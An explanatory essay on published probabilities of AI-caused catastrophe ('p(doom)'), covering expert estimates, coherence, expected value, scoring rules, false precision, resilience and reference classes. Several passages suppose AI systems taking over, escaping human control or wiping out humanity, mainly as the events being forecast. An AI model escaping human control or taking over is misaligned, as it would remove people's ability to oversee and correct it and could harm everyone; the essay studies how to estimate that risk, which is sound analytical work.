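# False precision in probabilities for unprecedented AI events, and expected values over astronomically large futures

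## Credences, expected values and the numbers given for AI catastrophe

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe. A credence, or subjective probability, is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term prospects. The term seems to have started in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. It appeared in newspapers in 2023, when several prominent AI researchers began to warn about the technology they had helped build.

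Nobody has ever observed an AI catastrophe, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases. Critics therefore say that the published figures have false precision, meaning that they are stated more exactly than the evidence supports. This matters because people calculate with these numbers. Some multiply the probability of extinction by the number of people now alive. Others multiply it by the number of lives the future could hold, which can make even a very small probability outweigh almost anything else.

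### What the speakers said

In September 2026 Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gathered some of the best-known estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe: 10–25% from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate; around 20% from Elon Musk; and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It also quotes Hinton telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

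Hinton has given several probabilities for AI catastrophe, but not all for the same event. The forum post *Geoffrey Hinton* transcribes a March 2023 CBS interview in which he was asked for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed and put it between "naught percent and 100 percent". In 2024 he said that his own impression was a risk of more than 50%, which he lowered to 10–20% to allow for what other people thought, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports that by April 2025 he gave a 10–20% chance that AI systems "will take over", and said that experts could agree on little more than a figure above 1% and below 99%. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a conference session at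 which he gave 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years and called all such numbers "gut feelings".

In a BBC interview in September 2026, Hinton said a 10% chance that all humans would die within ten years was "not unreasonable", but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). A Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), adds that he thought a figure of only 1% would be foolish, and that he had moved the likely date from 30 to 50 years away to perhaps ten years or less. So his range has stayed near 10–20% while the event changed from takeover to catastrophic harm to extinction, and the expected date moved decades closer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives Hinton's 10–20% as the chance of extinction, without showing that he had given the same range for a takeover, which some people might survive.

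In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called doom predictions "hurtful", as Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions*, and he said that Hinton's figure rested on neither science nor research. Hinton replied in the Guardian in October, an answer that Constantin (2026) also covers in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton said that he was not predicting anything but wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. By comparison, he said, people will not get into a car if they hear that it has a 10% chance of rolling over.

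This is a fair answer to Huang up to a point. A warning does not need a data set, and the passenger should stay out of the car whether the risk is 5% or 20%. But the comparison still depends on the rough size of the number, since people get into cars every day at a risk of one in a million. And a figure that its author offers to convey seriousness is a poor input to an expected value calculation.

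Amodei's figure is vaguer about the event. When the host of a public interview asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, Amodei said "I really hate that term" and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports. Because these add up to 100%, they leave no room for a middling future if taken literally, so either "badly" covers much more than extinction or he didn't mean the numbers literally. For Musk, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes the 20% as the risk that AI could destroy the world, but Hinton said he agreed with Musk and described it as the chance of a takeover.

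Second-hand lists lose even more information. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, put Musk at 10–30% and Yampolskiy at 99.9%. The 99.9% figure implies a one-in-1,000 chance of escape, while Axios' 99.99% implies one in 10,000. They list Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, at 46%, which is one of two figures he gave for different outcomes. They also explain that the entries shouldn't be compared, because many speakers name no date, they mean different things by "doom", and their answers depend heavily on what they assume about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond.

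The table lists some of the estimates with the question each one answers. A September 2026 post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is unusually specific about both the event and the date. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the post. Shane Legg and Victoria Krakovna work at Google DeepMind.

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Date or condition | Source |
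|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade | Axios |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Hinton, 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over | none given | Fortune |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | most humans die | within 10 years of building powerful AI | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | humanity irreversibly messes up its future | within 10 years of building powerful AI | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
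| Legg, 2011 | "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | human extinction or extreme suffering | within a year of roughly human-level AI | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Krakovna, 2023 | about 20% | Krakovna's own death from AI | before 2100 | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |

A figure can depend heavily on the period it covers and the conditions it assumes. If a 10% risk of extinction per decade stayed constant for fifty years, the chance of surviving would be 0.9^5, or about 59%, leaving about a 41% chance of extinction. Christiano's figures are conditional on somebody building powerful AI. A person who thought that only 50% likely, and saw no other route to the same outcome, would have to halve them before comparing them with Amodei's.

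Yudkowsky and Soares's website raises a further objection to using a single number. Someone with a high p(doom) may think the world cannot prevent the catastrophe, or may think it can but won't, and these views call for opposite responses. The page recommends giving several probabilities instead, each assuming a different choice by society. It also corrects Hinton, who had put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%, which the page calls "an insane degree of confidence".

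### Frequency, credence and coherence

Probability has two common meanings, frequency and credence. A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens. If a factory tests 10,000 bulbs and 200 fail, the frequency of failure is 2%. A credence is how strongly somebody believes a claim, which can be about a single event. A historian may be 70% confident that a letter is a forgery, although the letter either is one or isn't. Frequencies often guide credences. Someone who knows only that a bulb came from that factory has good reason to be 2% confident that it will fail.

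No such tally exists for AI catastrophe. Hubinger's figure is a credence, as are all the others. It cannot mean that one in ten civilisations that built this kind of AI died out, because nobody has observed even one attempt to build it. Yampolskiy can therefore give 99.99% while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", without either of them having made a counting error.

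Credences must still be coherent, which means they follow the laws of probability. Each lies between 0 and 1, a certainty gets 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. The credences in a claim and its denial must therefore add up to 1, and nobody can coherently think extinction more likely than existential catastrophe, which includes it.

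The usual argument for accepting the rules, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti worked out in the 1920s and 1930s, uses bets. Suppose Anna gives 0.4 to the claim that two governments will sign an AI treaty by 2030, and 0.7 to the claim that they won't. Anna then considers 40 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if they sign, and 70 cents a fair price for one that pays a dollar if they don't. A bookmaker sells Anna both for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so Anna loses ten cents whatever the governments do. If the credences had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from Anna instead, again at a sure profit. Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, so the tickets are a thought experiment in that case, but the fault in the arithmetic would be the same. The argument assumes that a person has a single price at which they would take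 either side of a bet, which people who prefer ranges of probabilities dispute.

Probabilities can be coherent and still be badly wrong. Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, while Grey and Segerie list LeCun at under 0.01%. Each man's probabilities for and against doom add up to 1, so no bookmaker could guarantee a profit from him, but the two estimates cannot both be near the truth.

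### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a health project has a 50% chance of saving 10 lives, a 30% chance of saving 40 and a 20% chance of saving none, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 0 = 17 lives. This is the average over a long run of such projects, though no single one would save exactly 17. For a one-off choice, people use expected value to rank the options.

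The mathematician Timothy Gowers does the same calculation for AI in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and 0.001 × 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. This calculation treats the 0.1% as a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If it meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the result would be 820,000.

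Gowers's calculation doesn't use p(doom), only the reduction in it. A fall from 50% to 49.9% saves as many expected lives as a fall from 2% to 1.9%, so Gowers can do the calculation even though he says he is far too uncertain to defend any position on the risk. The result depends on the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which he offers as a supposition. That figure is no easier to check than the risk itself, because there is no record of how far theoretical work by mathematicians has lowered the chance of extinction in the past. He also counts only people alive now. Including people who might live later would make the total many orders of magnitude larger, but it would still depend on the same unchecked figure.

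### Calibration and scoring

Forecasters can test credences once outcomes are known. One test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If somebody gives 20% to each of 50 claims and 10 come true, those credences are well calibrated, but if 25 come true, they were far too low.

But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 20 days in 100, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Scoring rules, which grade probability forecasts once the outcome is known, can distinguish this forecaster from a better one. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. The constant 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 on each wet day and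 0.2² = 0.04 on each dry one, an average of 0.16. Suppose a second forecaster says 80% on 20 of the days, 16 of them wet, and 5% on the other 80, 4 of them wet. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but averages 0.07.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and scores closer to zero are better. A 20% forecast scores ln 0.2 = −1.61 if the event happens and ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it doesn't. The log score distinguishes between extreme forecasts that get nearly the same Brier score. If the catastrophe never happens, forecasts of 99.9% and 99.99% have Brier scores of 0.998 and 0.9998, but log scores of −6.9 and −9.2. A forecaster who says 0% scores minus infinity if the event happens, and Grey and Segerie list one person, the investor Marc Andreessen, at exactly 0%.

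Forecasters get their best expected Brier or log score by reporting their real credence. For example, someone whose credence is 0.2 and who reports *q* expects a Brier score of 0.2(1 − *q*)² + 0.8*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* is 0.2.

None of this helps much with a single event that nobody would survive to grade. Harford describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested vague pundits by pinning down their claims and waiting for a deadline. Harford notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the claim is that everyone will die. If the deadline passes and people are still here, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01, one of 20% scores 0.04, and one of zero scores best. But someone who said 10% thought survival nine times as likely as extinction, so survival hardly counts against them. Forecasters can build a record on other questions, and tournaments have collected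 group estimates of the risk from forecasters with such records. Whether those records carry over to extinction risk is part of the larger question of how exact a credence about an unprecedented event can be. The other question is what happens when someone multiplies that credence by an enormous value.

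## What makes a probability falsely precise

A probability is falsely precise when it is stated more exactly than the evidence supports. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, the physician Gregory Lewis gives the example of a new treatment on which one in seven patients recovers. The doctor shouldn't report a recovery rate of 14.285%. The number of digits the doctor can justify depends on the number of patients. With only seven, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to about 58%, so even 14% is too exact. With 7,000, the interval shrinks to about 13.5% to 15.1%, and 14% is reasonable. To justify the third decimal place, the doctor would need about 19 billion patients, more than twice the world's population.

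A credence about AI catastrophe has no sample size, so nobody can use this method to work out how many of its digits are justified. But it can be falsely precise, because listeners usually take a figure like 12% as more than a report of the speaker's belief. Lewis imagines a forecaster who guesses, off the top of the head, that there is a 12% chance of the UN declaring a famine in South Sudan this year. People may assume that the guess is accurate to the nearest percent, and it isn't. Researchers can still check whether rounding a large set of forecasts makes them less accurate, and forecasters can say how much they would expect their numbers to change if they learned more.

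### Other faults that look similar

A forecast can be badly wrong without being too precise. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a 2.3% chance to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The systems did so in July 2025. The forecast was too low, but the decimal did no harm, since rounding to 2% would have worsened its Brier score only from 0.95 to 0.96. An estimate can also be falsely precise but nearly right, as when a visitor guesses that a jar holds 1,137 sweets and happens to be within three of the correct number.

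False precision is different from bad calibration. Suppose a weather forecaster who says 20% every morning starts adding random digits, saying 19.37% one day and 20.64% the next. It still rains on about a fifth of those days, so the forecasts are as well calibrated as before, but the new digits carry no information. Somebody who says "90%" about claims that come true 60% of the time is badly calibrated, even though the number is round.

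Writing a probability with more or fewer digits doesn't help if the event is vaguely defined. Amodei's 25% would be no clearer as "about a quarter" or 25.0%. Hubinger's "over 10%" is a less precise number, but it is clear which event it refers to.

### Resilience

When people complain of false precision, they most often mean low resilience. A credence is more resilient the less a person should expect further evidence to move it. Suppose Maria has flipped a coin 10,000 times and seen 5,000 heads. She is also about to watch a wrestling match between two people she has never heard of. She gives 50% to heads on the next flip and 50% to the first wrestler winning.

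Now the coin lands heads four times in a row, and Maria learns that the first wrestler has won all four of the pair's earlier matches. Laplace's rule of succession shows how differently she should react. It assumes that every possible long-run success rate was equally likely at the start, and sets the credence in another success at (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). That gives 5,005/10,006, or 50.02%, for the coin and 5/6, or 83%, for the wrestler. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *credal resilience* makes the same comparison with a tested coin and an untested one.

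The difference matters only if Maria can investigate before she bets. If she has to bet immediately, a ticket that pays a dollar is worth 50 cents to her in either case. But suppose a bookmaker sells tickets on both wrestlers at 50 cents, and an hour with the record books would raise her credence in one of them to 80%. She could then buy a ticket on that wrestler with an expected profit of 30 cents. Further study of the coin would earn her nothing. More generally, information is usually worth more to people whose credences have low resilience (see the entry on *credal resilience*).

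Maria's 50% for the wrestler is not falsely precise in itself, because nothing she knows favours either side. It would mislead only if she let a listener think it rested on evidence like the coin's. A very resilient credence can still have too many digits. If the coin had landed heads 5,037 times in 10,000 flips, an estimate of 50.37% would be hard to shift by much, but its standard error would be half a percentage point, so the last two digits would be noise.

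### What happens when forecasts are rounded

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean that the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses this episode to show how vague words can mislead. It also quotes the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who thinks numbers are worse. He asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and says the analyst is relying on gut feeling either way.

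If Lowenthal is right, rounding analysts' numbers should not make them less accurate. It might even make them more accurate, since people tend to be overconfident and rounding pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team funded by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered topics such as elections, economic growth in China and nuclear tests in North Korea. Each was worded precisely enough for a judge to later record a yes or a no, so the test excluded vague events.

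The researchers scored the original forecasts, rounded them, and scored them again. They rounded by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into bins and replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. They then averaged the Brier scores for each question and calculated the percentage change. If a group's score on a question went from 0.160 to 0.200, rounding had made it 25% worse.

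They chose the numbers of bins to match the language that intelligence reports use. Phrases such as "we judge" only indicate that something is more likely than not, which makes two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three. The official 2015 guidelines have seven phrases covering unequal ranges, with narrow ones at the ends ("remote" means 1–5% and "almost certain" means 95–99%). The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became. Superforecasters here are each year's top 2% of performers.

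| Rounded to | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bins | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |
| 3 bins | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| 7 equal bins | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| 7 official bins | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |

So the numbers carried information that words would have lost. Even untrained people working alone did 15% worse on average when their forecasts were rounded to two bins. But for most forecasters, using seven bins eliminated nearly all of the loss, and only the best gained much from finer distinctions.

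The 562% is an average of percentage changes, which are very large wherever the original score was close to zero. A forecast of 95% for an event that happens scores 0.0025. Rounded to 75%, it scores 0.0625, which is 25 times as bad but only 0.06 higher. The superforecasters' average score therefore didn't rise from 0.093 to more than 0.6. That would be impossible, because with two bins every forecast becomes 25% or 75%, and the worst possible score is 0.5625. The median change of 141.7% better reflects the effect of rounding on a typical question.

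Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins into which they could round forecasts without a detectable loss of accuracy. For the average superforecaster, this threshold was 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. Using regressions, they estimated that it was between three and four bins for a typical forecaster outside that group. These thresholds depend partly on how many forecasts a person made, because a small loss is easier to detect in a larger sample. Lewis therefore argues that precision finer than the threshold isn't worthless. Someone torn between 10% and 15% but leaning towards 10% may say 12%, and that lean can be informative on average even if no study is large enough to show it.

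He also argues that rounding can't reliably improve forecasts, but one result seems to contradict this. When the researchers rounded forecasts below about 14% and above about 86%, the median Brier score across all forecasters improved by 0.5% and the median log score by 7.5%, though the mean Brier score got worse. The medians probably improved because rounding reduces overconfidence. It turns a forecast of 1% into about 7%, for example, which greatly reduces the penalty if the event happens. But raising all the low forecasts while keeping them in order could give the same benefit without losing the order, as rounding does. Superforecasters were less prone to overconfidence, and rounding worsened their scores most at these extremes.

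Many of the p(doom) figures lie at these extremes, including LeCun's under 0.01% and Yampolskiy's 99.99%. The study provides no support for distinctions that fine. About three quarters of its forecasts were multiples of 5%, so it provides little evidence even for distinguishing 12% from 13%.

The study's most important limit is that it tested short-range forecasts, made on average 76 days before a question closed. The results held for the shorter and longer waits within the data, but the end of 2100 is about 27,000 days away, some 350 times that average. Earlier research doesn't fill the gap. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), Tetlock's study of expert political judgement had no data that directly tested whether forecasts more than three to five years ahead are futile. It did include a few questions about periods of up to a century, but the longest can't be scored until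 2097.

There is some reason to expect forecasts to support less precision the further ahead they look. In the tournament, forecasters who had answered more questions or had an hour's training in probability tended to be better at using fine distinctions, while education and numeracy made no measurable difference. People seem to acquire this skill through practice, and forecasters can't practise on questions about 2100 and learn from the answers.

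### Stating resilience beside the number

Lewis proposes keeping the precise number and stating how resilient it is. The forecaster might say "12%, but if I spent another five hours on this I'd expect to move by 6 points", instead of "about 10%" or "fairly unlikely". The listener then gets the best estimate and a warning about how much to rely on it.

He gives two ways of doing this. If the true value will become known, as with somebody's height, the forecaster can state a margin of error around it. Otherwise, the forecaster can state a margin relative to a better estimator, such as the same person after more work or the median of a group of superforecasters. A claim about extinction by 2100 needs the second kind of margin, because the outcome will be a yes or a no, and nobody will be able to tell from it whether 12% was the right credence in 2026.

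A coherent forecaster can't expect their probability to move in a particular direction, because if they expected it to end up higher, it should already be higher. For someone at 12%, "I'd expect to move by 6 points" must therefore mean something like an even chance of moving to 6% or 18%. Lewis also gives the example of "0.37", with an expected move up or down by a factor of two. Doubling to 0.74 and halving to 0.185 would average 0.46 if they were equally likely, so halving has to be twice as likely as doubling to keep the average at 0.37.

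The same reasoning shows how little five hours of thought would settle about 2100. Someone who starts at 12% and eventually learns the answer will end at 0% or 100%, so the expected total squared change is 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.106. Squared changes can be added up like this because a coherent person can't predict the direction of the next change. A 6-point move contributes 0.06², or 0.0036, which is about 3% of the total. The other 97% would have to come from evidence that further reading can't supply, such as how more capable AI systems behave and whether methods for controlling them work.

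A forecast for 2100 would be more useful if the forecaster named that evidence, for example by saying "12% now, but 30% if an AI system has seriously escaped human control by 2035, and 5% if none has". This implies a 28% credence in such an escape, because 0.28 × 30% + 0.72 × 5% = 12%. Others can dispute that figure now and score it by 2035.

The comparison with superforecasters is easier to check, because someone can ask them. But it measures how far an estimate is from a panel's, and the Olympiad forecast shows that a panel can be far off about AI. The fact that a number stays the same also doesn't show that it is resilient. Hinton's 10–20% stayed the same even when the event it referred to and the expected date changed.

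### Absolute and relative precision

Suppose one person gives a 0.4% chance of human extinction from AI this century and another gives 3%. The second estimate is 7.5 times the first, although a difference of 2.6 percentage points sounds like near agreement.

The Brier score depends on the absolute error in a probability, whereas expected losses change in proportion to the probability. If the right credence is 3%, someone who says 0.4% can expect a score that is worse by 0.026², or about 0.0007. Saying 50% when the right credence is 52.6% worsens the expected score by the same amount. But with 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.4% risk that everyone dies means about 33 million expected deaths, and a 3% risk means 246 million. Going from 50% to 52.6% raises expected deaths by only about 5%.

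A forecaster can therefore have an excellent Brier score and still be useless for calculating the expected loss from an unlikely disaster. The log score is better for this purpose. On average, it penalises forecasting 0.4% when the true probability is 3% about 26 times as heavily as forecasting 50% when the true probability is 52.6%.

Rounding that looks harmless in Friedman and colleagues' results can cause large errors when probabilities are this small. Sorting probabilities into seven equal bins would turn both 0.4% and 3% into about 7%, or 586 million expected deaths. Rounding to the nearest whole percent would turn 0.4% into zero, removing 33 million expected deaths from the calculation. This is a strong argument for Lewis's advice to keep the unrounded number, at least while calculating. In his own, milder example, rounding the famine risk from 12% to 10% puts an error of one sixth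 into every later step.

A critic can object that a conclusion is too fragile to trust if it changes when a probability drops from 12% to 10%. Lewis replies that this sensitivity is a reason to investigate the 12% further, and that if nobody can, the decision should still rest on the best available guess. That is a reasonable rule for making decisions, but it doesn't make the conclusion more reliable. If the evidence can't distinguish 0.4% from 3%, an expected loss of 33 million deaths is uncertain by at least a factor of 7.5, and anyone who cites that figure should say so. This doesn't settle whether a range should replace the single number.

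In a calculation like Gowers's, the reduction in risk is the quantity that needs relative precision. Someone whose estimate would move by 6 percentage points after five hours' thought can't detect a fall from 10% to 9.9% by estimating the risk twice and subtracting. They need to estimate the reduction directly, perhaps as the share of the risk that a safety measure would remove. If the risk is 10% and that share could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, the expected number of lives saved is between 820,000 and 82 million.

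## Whether an event without precedent gives evidence for any particular number

### Knight, Keynes and the subjectivist reply

Economists argued about the odds of unprecedented events long before AI. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) tried to explain why competition doesn't wipe out all profit, and his explanation depends on how people arrive at a probability. A gambler can work out from the shape of a die that a six has a one-in-six chance. A fire insurer can't deduce the chance that a house will burn, but can estimate it by counting how many similar houses burned in the past. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few other decisions are similar enough to count. Knight called the gambler's and the insurer's odds "risk" and the manufacturer's guess "uncertainty".

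The difference matters in business because insurers can pool risks. With 10,000 houses that each have a 0.5% chance of burning in a year, an insurer can expect about 50 fires and add their cost to the premiums. The manufacturer has nothing to pool, and Knight thought profit came from facing that kind of uncertainty. Nobody could pool the risk of human extinction even if they knew the exact odds, since there is only one humanity.

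But Knight thought that business owners like the manufacturer do form a fraction, such as three chances in four, and act on it as they would on any other odds. For somebody making a single, isolated decision, he saw "no difference for conduct" between measurable and unmeasurable odds. He called it "fatally misleading", though, to treat the fraction as objective. He also thought that these kinds of probability shade into one another, because nothing is completely unique and no two things are exactly alike.

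Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability of a European war, of a given copper price in twenty years' time, or of a new invention becoming obsolete. "We simply do not know," he wrote. He added that because people still have to act, they behave as though they had multiplied every advantage and disadvantage by its probability.

At least one of Keynes's examples now looks too pessimistic. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021 and reached 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. One success proves little, but the Good Judgment Project's political forecasts were also informative. Most of that project's questions closed within months, so they are not evidence that people can usefully forecast the price of copper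 in twenty years, let alone AI in 2100.

AI may also be a harder case than Knight's. His manufacturer can at least list what might happen, but *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can list all the harms that the most advanced AI might cause. If so, adding up the probabilities of known routes to catastrophe leaves out every route that nobody has thought of. A credence in extinction by any route covers the unknown ones too, but only because its author has guessed how much to add for them.

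Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and, later, Leonard Savage rejected the idea that some beliefs are too uncertain to have a number. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, treated a degree of belief as a readiness to act, which a person's choices between bets can reveal. Suppose Priya can have a ticket that pays $100 if people land on Mars before 2050, or one that pays $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She prefers the Mars ticket if 30 of the balls are red, prefers the urn ticket if 50 are, and values them equally if 40 are. Her credence in a landing is then 40%, although nobody has landed on Mars before. In 1954 Savage proved that anyone whose choices follow certain consistency rules acts as if they were maximising expected value with a single set of probabilities. One rule is that somebody who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

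The method can be extended to extinction, even though nobody could collect on the bet. Suppose a government refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure that it believes would halve the risk. If it values each of 8.2 billion lives at $10 million and goes by expected value, it must think the risk is below about one in 41 million.

This is a good answer to anyone who says that an unprecedented event can't have a probability, but it doesn't answer the charge of false precision. Priya's choices show what she believes, not whether she has good reason to believe it, and some people's numbers depend heavily on how someone asks for them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which the public gave a median 2% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. When the researchers asked for a "1-in-X" chance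 instead, and gave examples such as being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* quotes Ramsey's earlier warning that a degree of belief "has no precise meaning unless we specify how it is to be measured".

### Three ways to support a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, largely accept that people can give probabilities for one-off events. They object that the evidence for AI extinction is too thin to support any of the published numbers. Their argument has five premises:

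1. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by counting past cases, by reasoning from a model that both of them trust, or by asking the sceptic to rely on the forecaster's judgement.
2. No past cases resemble AI extinction closely enough to count.
3. Nobody has a trusted model from which to deduce its probability.
4. Judgement is not a separate source of evidence. A good hunch must also draw on past cases or on a model, even if the forecaster can't explain how.
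5. A forecaster's record on other questions can't make up for what is missing.

They conclude that the numbers are guesses, and that governments, which owe the public an explanation for costly policies, shouldn't rely on them.

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, and can narrow the group by age or type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate reasoning from a model with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes puts the chance that a stakeout will catch a thief at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is smashing busts of Napoleon to find a jewel hidden in one of six, and that everything else about his behaviour is predictable. This estimate requires no record of earlier thefts, but it depends on Holmes's theory of the thief being right.

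The list of three is close to Knight's, and it is hard to think of a fourth item, so most of the argument depends on whether past cases and trusted models really are missing. Narayanan and Kapoor support the fourth premise with reasons that forecasters wrote down during a large tournament on existential risk in 2022. One was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that AI might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. Few of the forecasters used quantitative models, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed.

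### What makes asteroids easier

A large asteroid could also cause human extinction, and nobody has ever recorded an impact of that size. Scientists can still estimate the probability of one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impacts become less frequent as their energy rises.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, impacts with at least one unit of energy happen once a year, those with at least 10 units once in 8 years, and those with at least 100 units once in 64 years. Each tenfold rise in energy makes them eight times rarer. Suppose it would take 100 million units to throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Physicists can estimate such a threshold partly from nuclear weapons tests, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain. The threshold is eight tenfold steps above one unit, so an impact this large should happen about once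 in 8⁸, or 17 million, years, which is a chance of about 1 in 170,000 per century.

Even this estimate is sensitive to small errors. If impacts became seven times rarer at each step, the interval would be 5.8 million years, and if they became nine times rarer, it would be 43 million. But scientists agree on the physics, which is the same for large and small rocks. They can also check the estimate against craters and against telescope counts of asteroids that haven't hit anything.

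Data on many small events isn't enough to estimate the chance of an unprecedented one without a mechanism that scientists understand. titotal takes a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths follows a similar pattern, and extrapolates that pattern to the death of the whole human population. The result is a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The pattern holds over about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers seven more. The exponent that describes how quickly attacks become rarer as the number of deaths rises also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, changing the exponent from 1.5 to 3 changes the answer by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion.

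Extinction caused by AI lacks even a data set like the one for terrorism. AI has caused few recorded deaths, and nobody has reason to think that accidents with today's systems would scale up to extinction. Several researchers have tried to model part of the problem by assuming that an AI system as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain, then estimating when that much would be available. Narayanan and Kapoor think those assumptions are far shakier than the ones behind the asteroid estimate, and point out that none of this work addresses whether people would lose control of such a system.

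As titotal notes, astronomers can estimate how often a large asteroid would hit Earth, but they can't calculate in the same way whether people would deflect it. For AI, nearly all of the risk depends on what people do, including whether they build the dangerous system at all.

Some parts of an unprecedented event can still have good models. Carpenter and colleagues describe a scenario that the US government sent to insurers in 2024, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The government specified the amount of explosive and the wind speed, and asked the insurers to estimate their losses. They can do this because they know what they insure and where the wind would carry the dust, although no such attack has ever happened. They don't have to estimate how likely the attack is. Carpenter and colleagues want separate teams to write detailed scenarios for AI and have insurers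 estimate the loss and probability of each. That could greatly improve the estimates of losses, but the probability of each scenario would still depend on what attackers, companies and governments chose to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor's third premise therefore holds for the overall probability of human extinction from AI, but not for every quantity used to estimate it.

### Choosing the past cases

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how often an event happens. The reference class problem is that any event belongs to many such sets, which can give different frequencies. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the eurozone, which no country had done by 2015. Forecasters could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

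For AI extinction, the choice can largely determine the probability. Suppose Omar lists 100 major technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. Laplace's rule of succession, which gave Maria 83% for her wrestler, gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1%, that the next one will. Lena thinks of powerful AI as a new kind of intelligent being, so she counts other humans who met *Homo sapiens*. Her list is Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*, all of them extinct, and the same rule gives her 4/5, or 80%.

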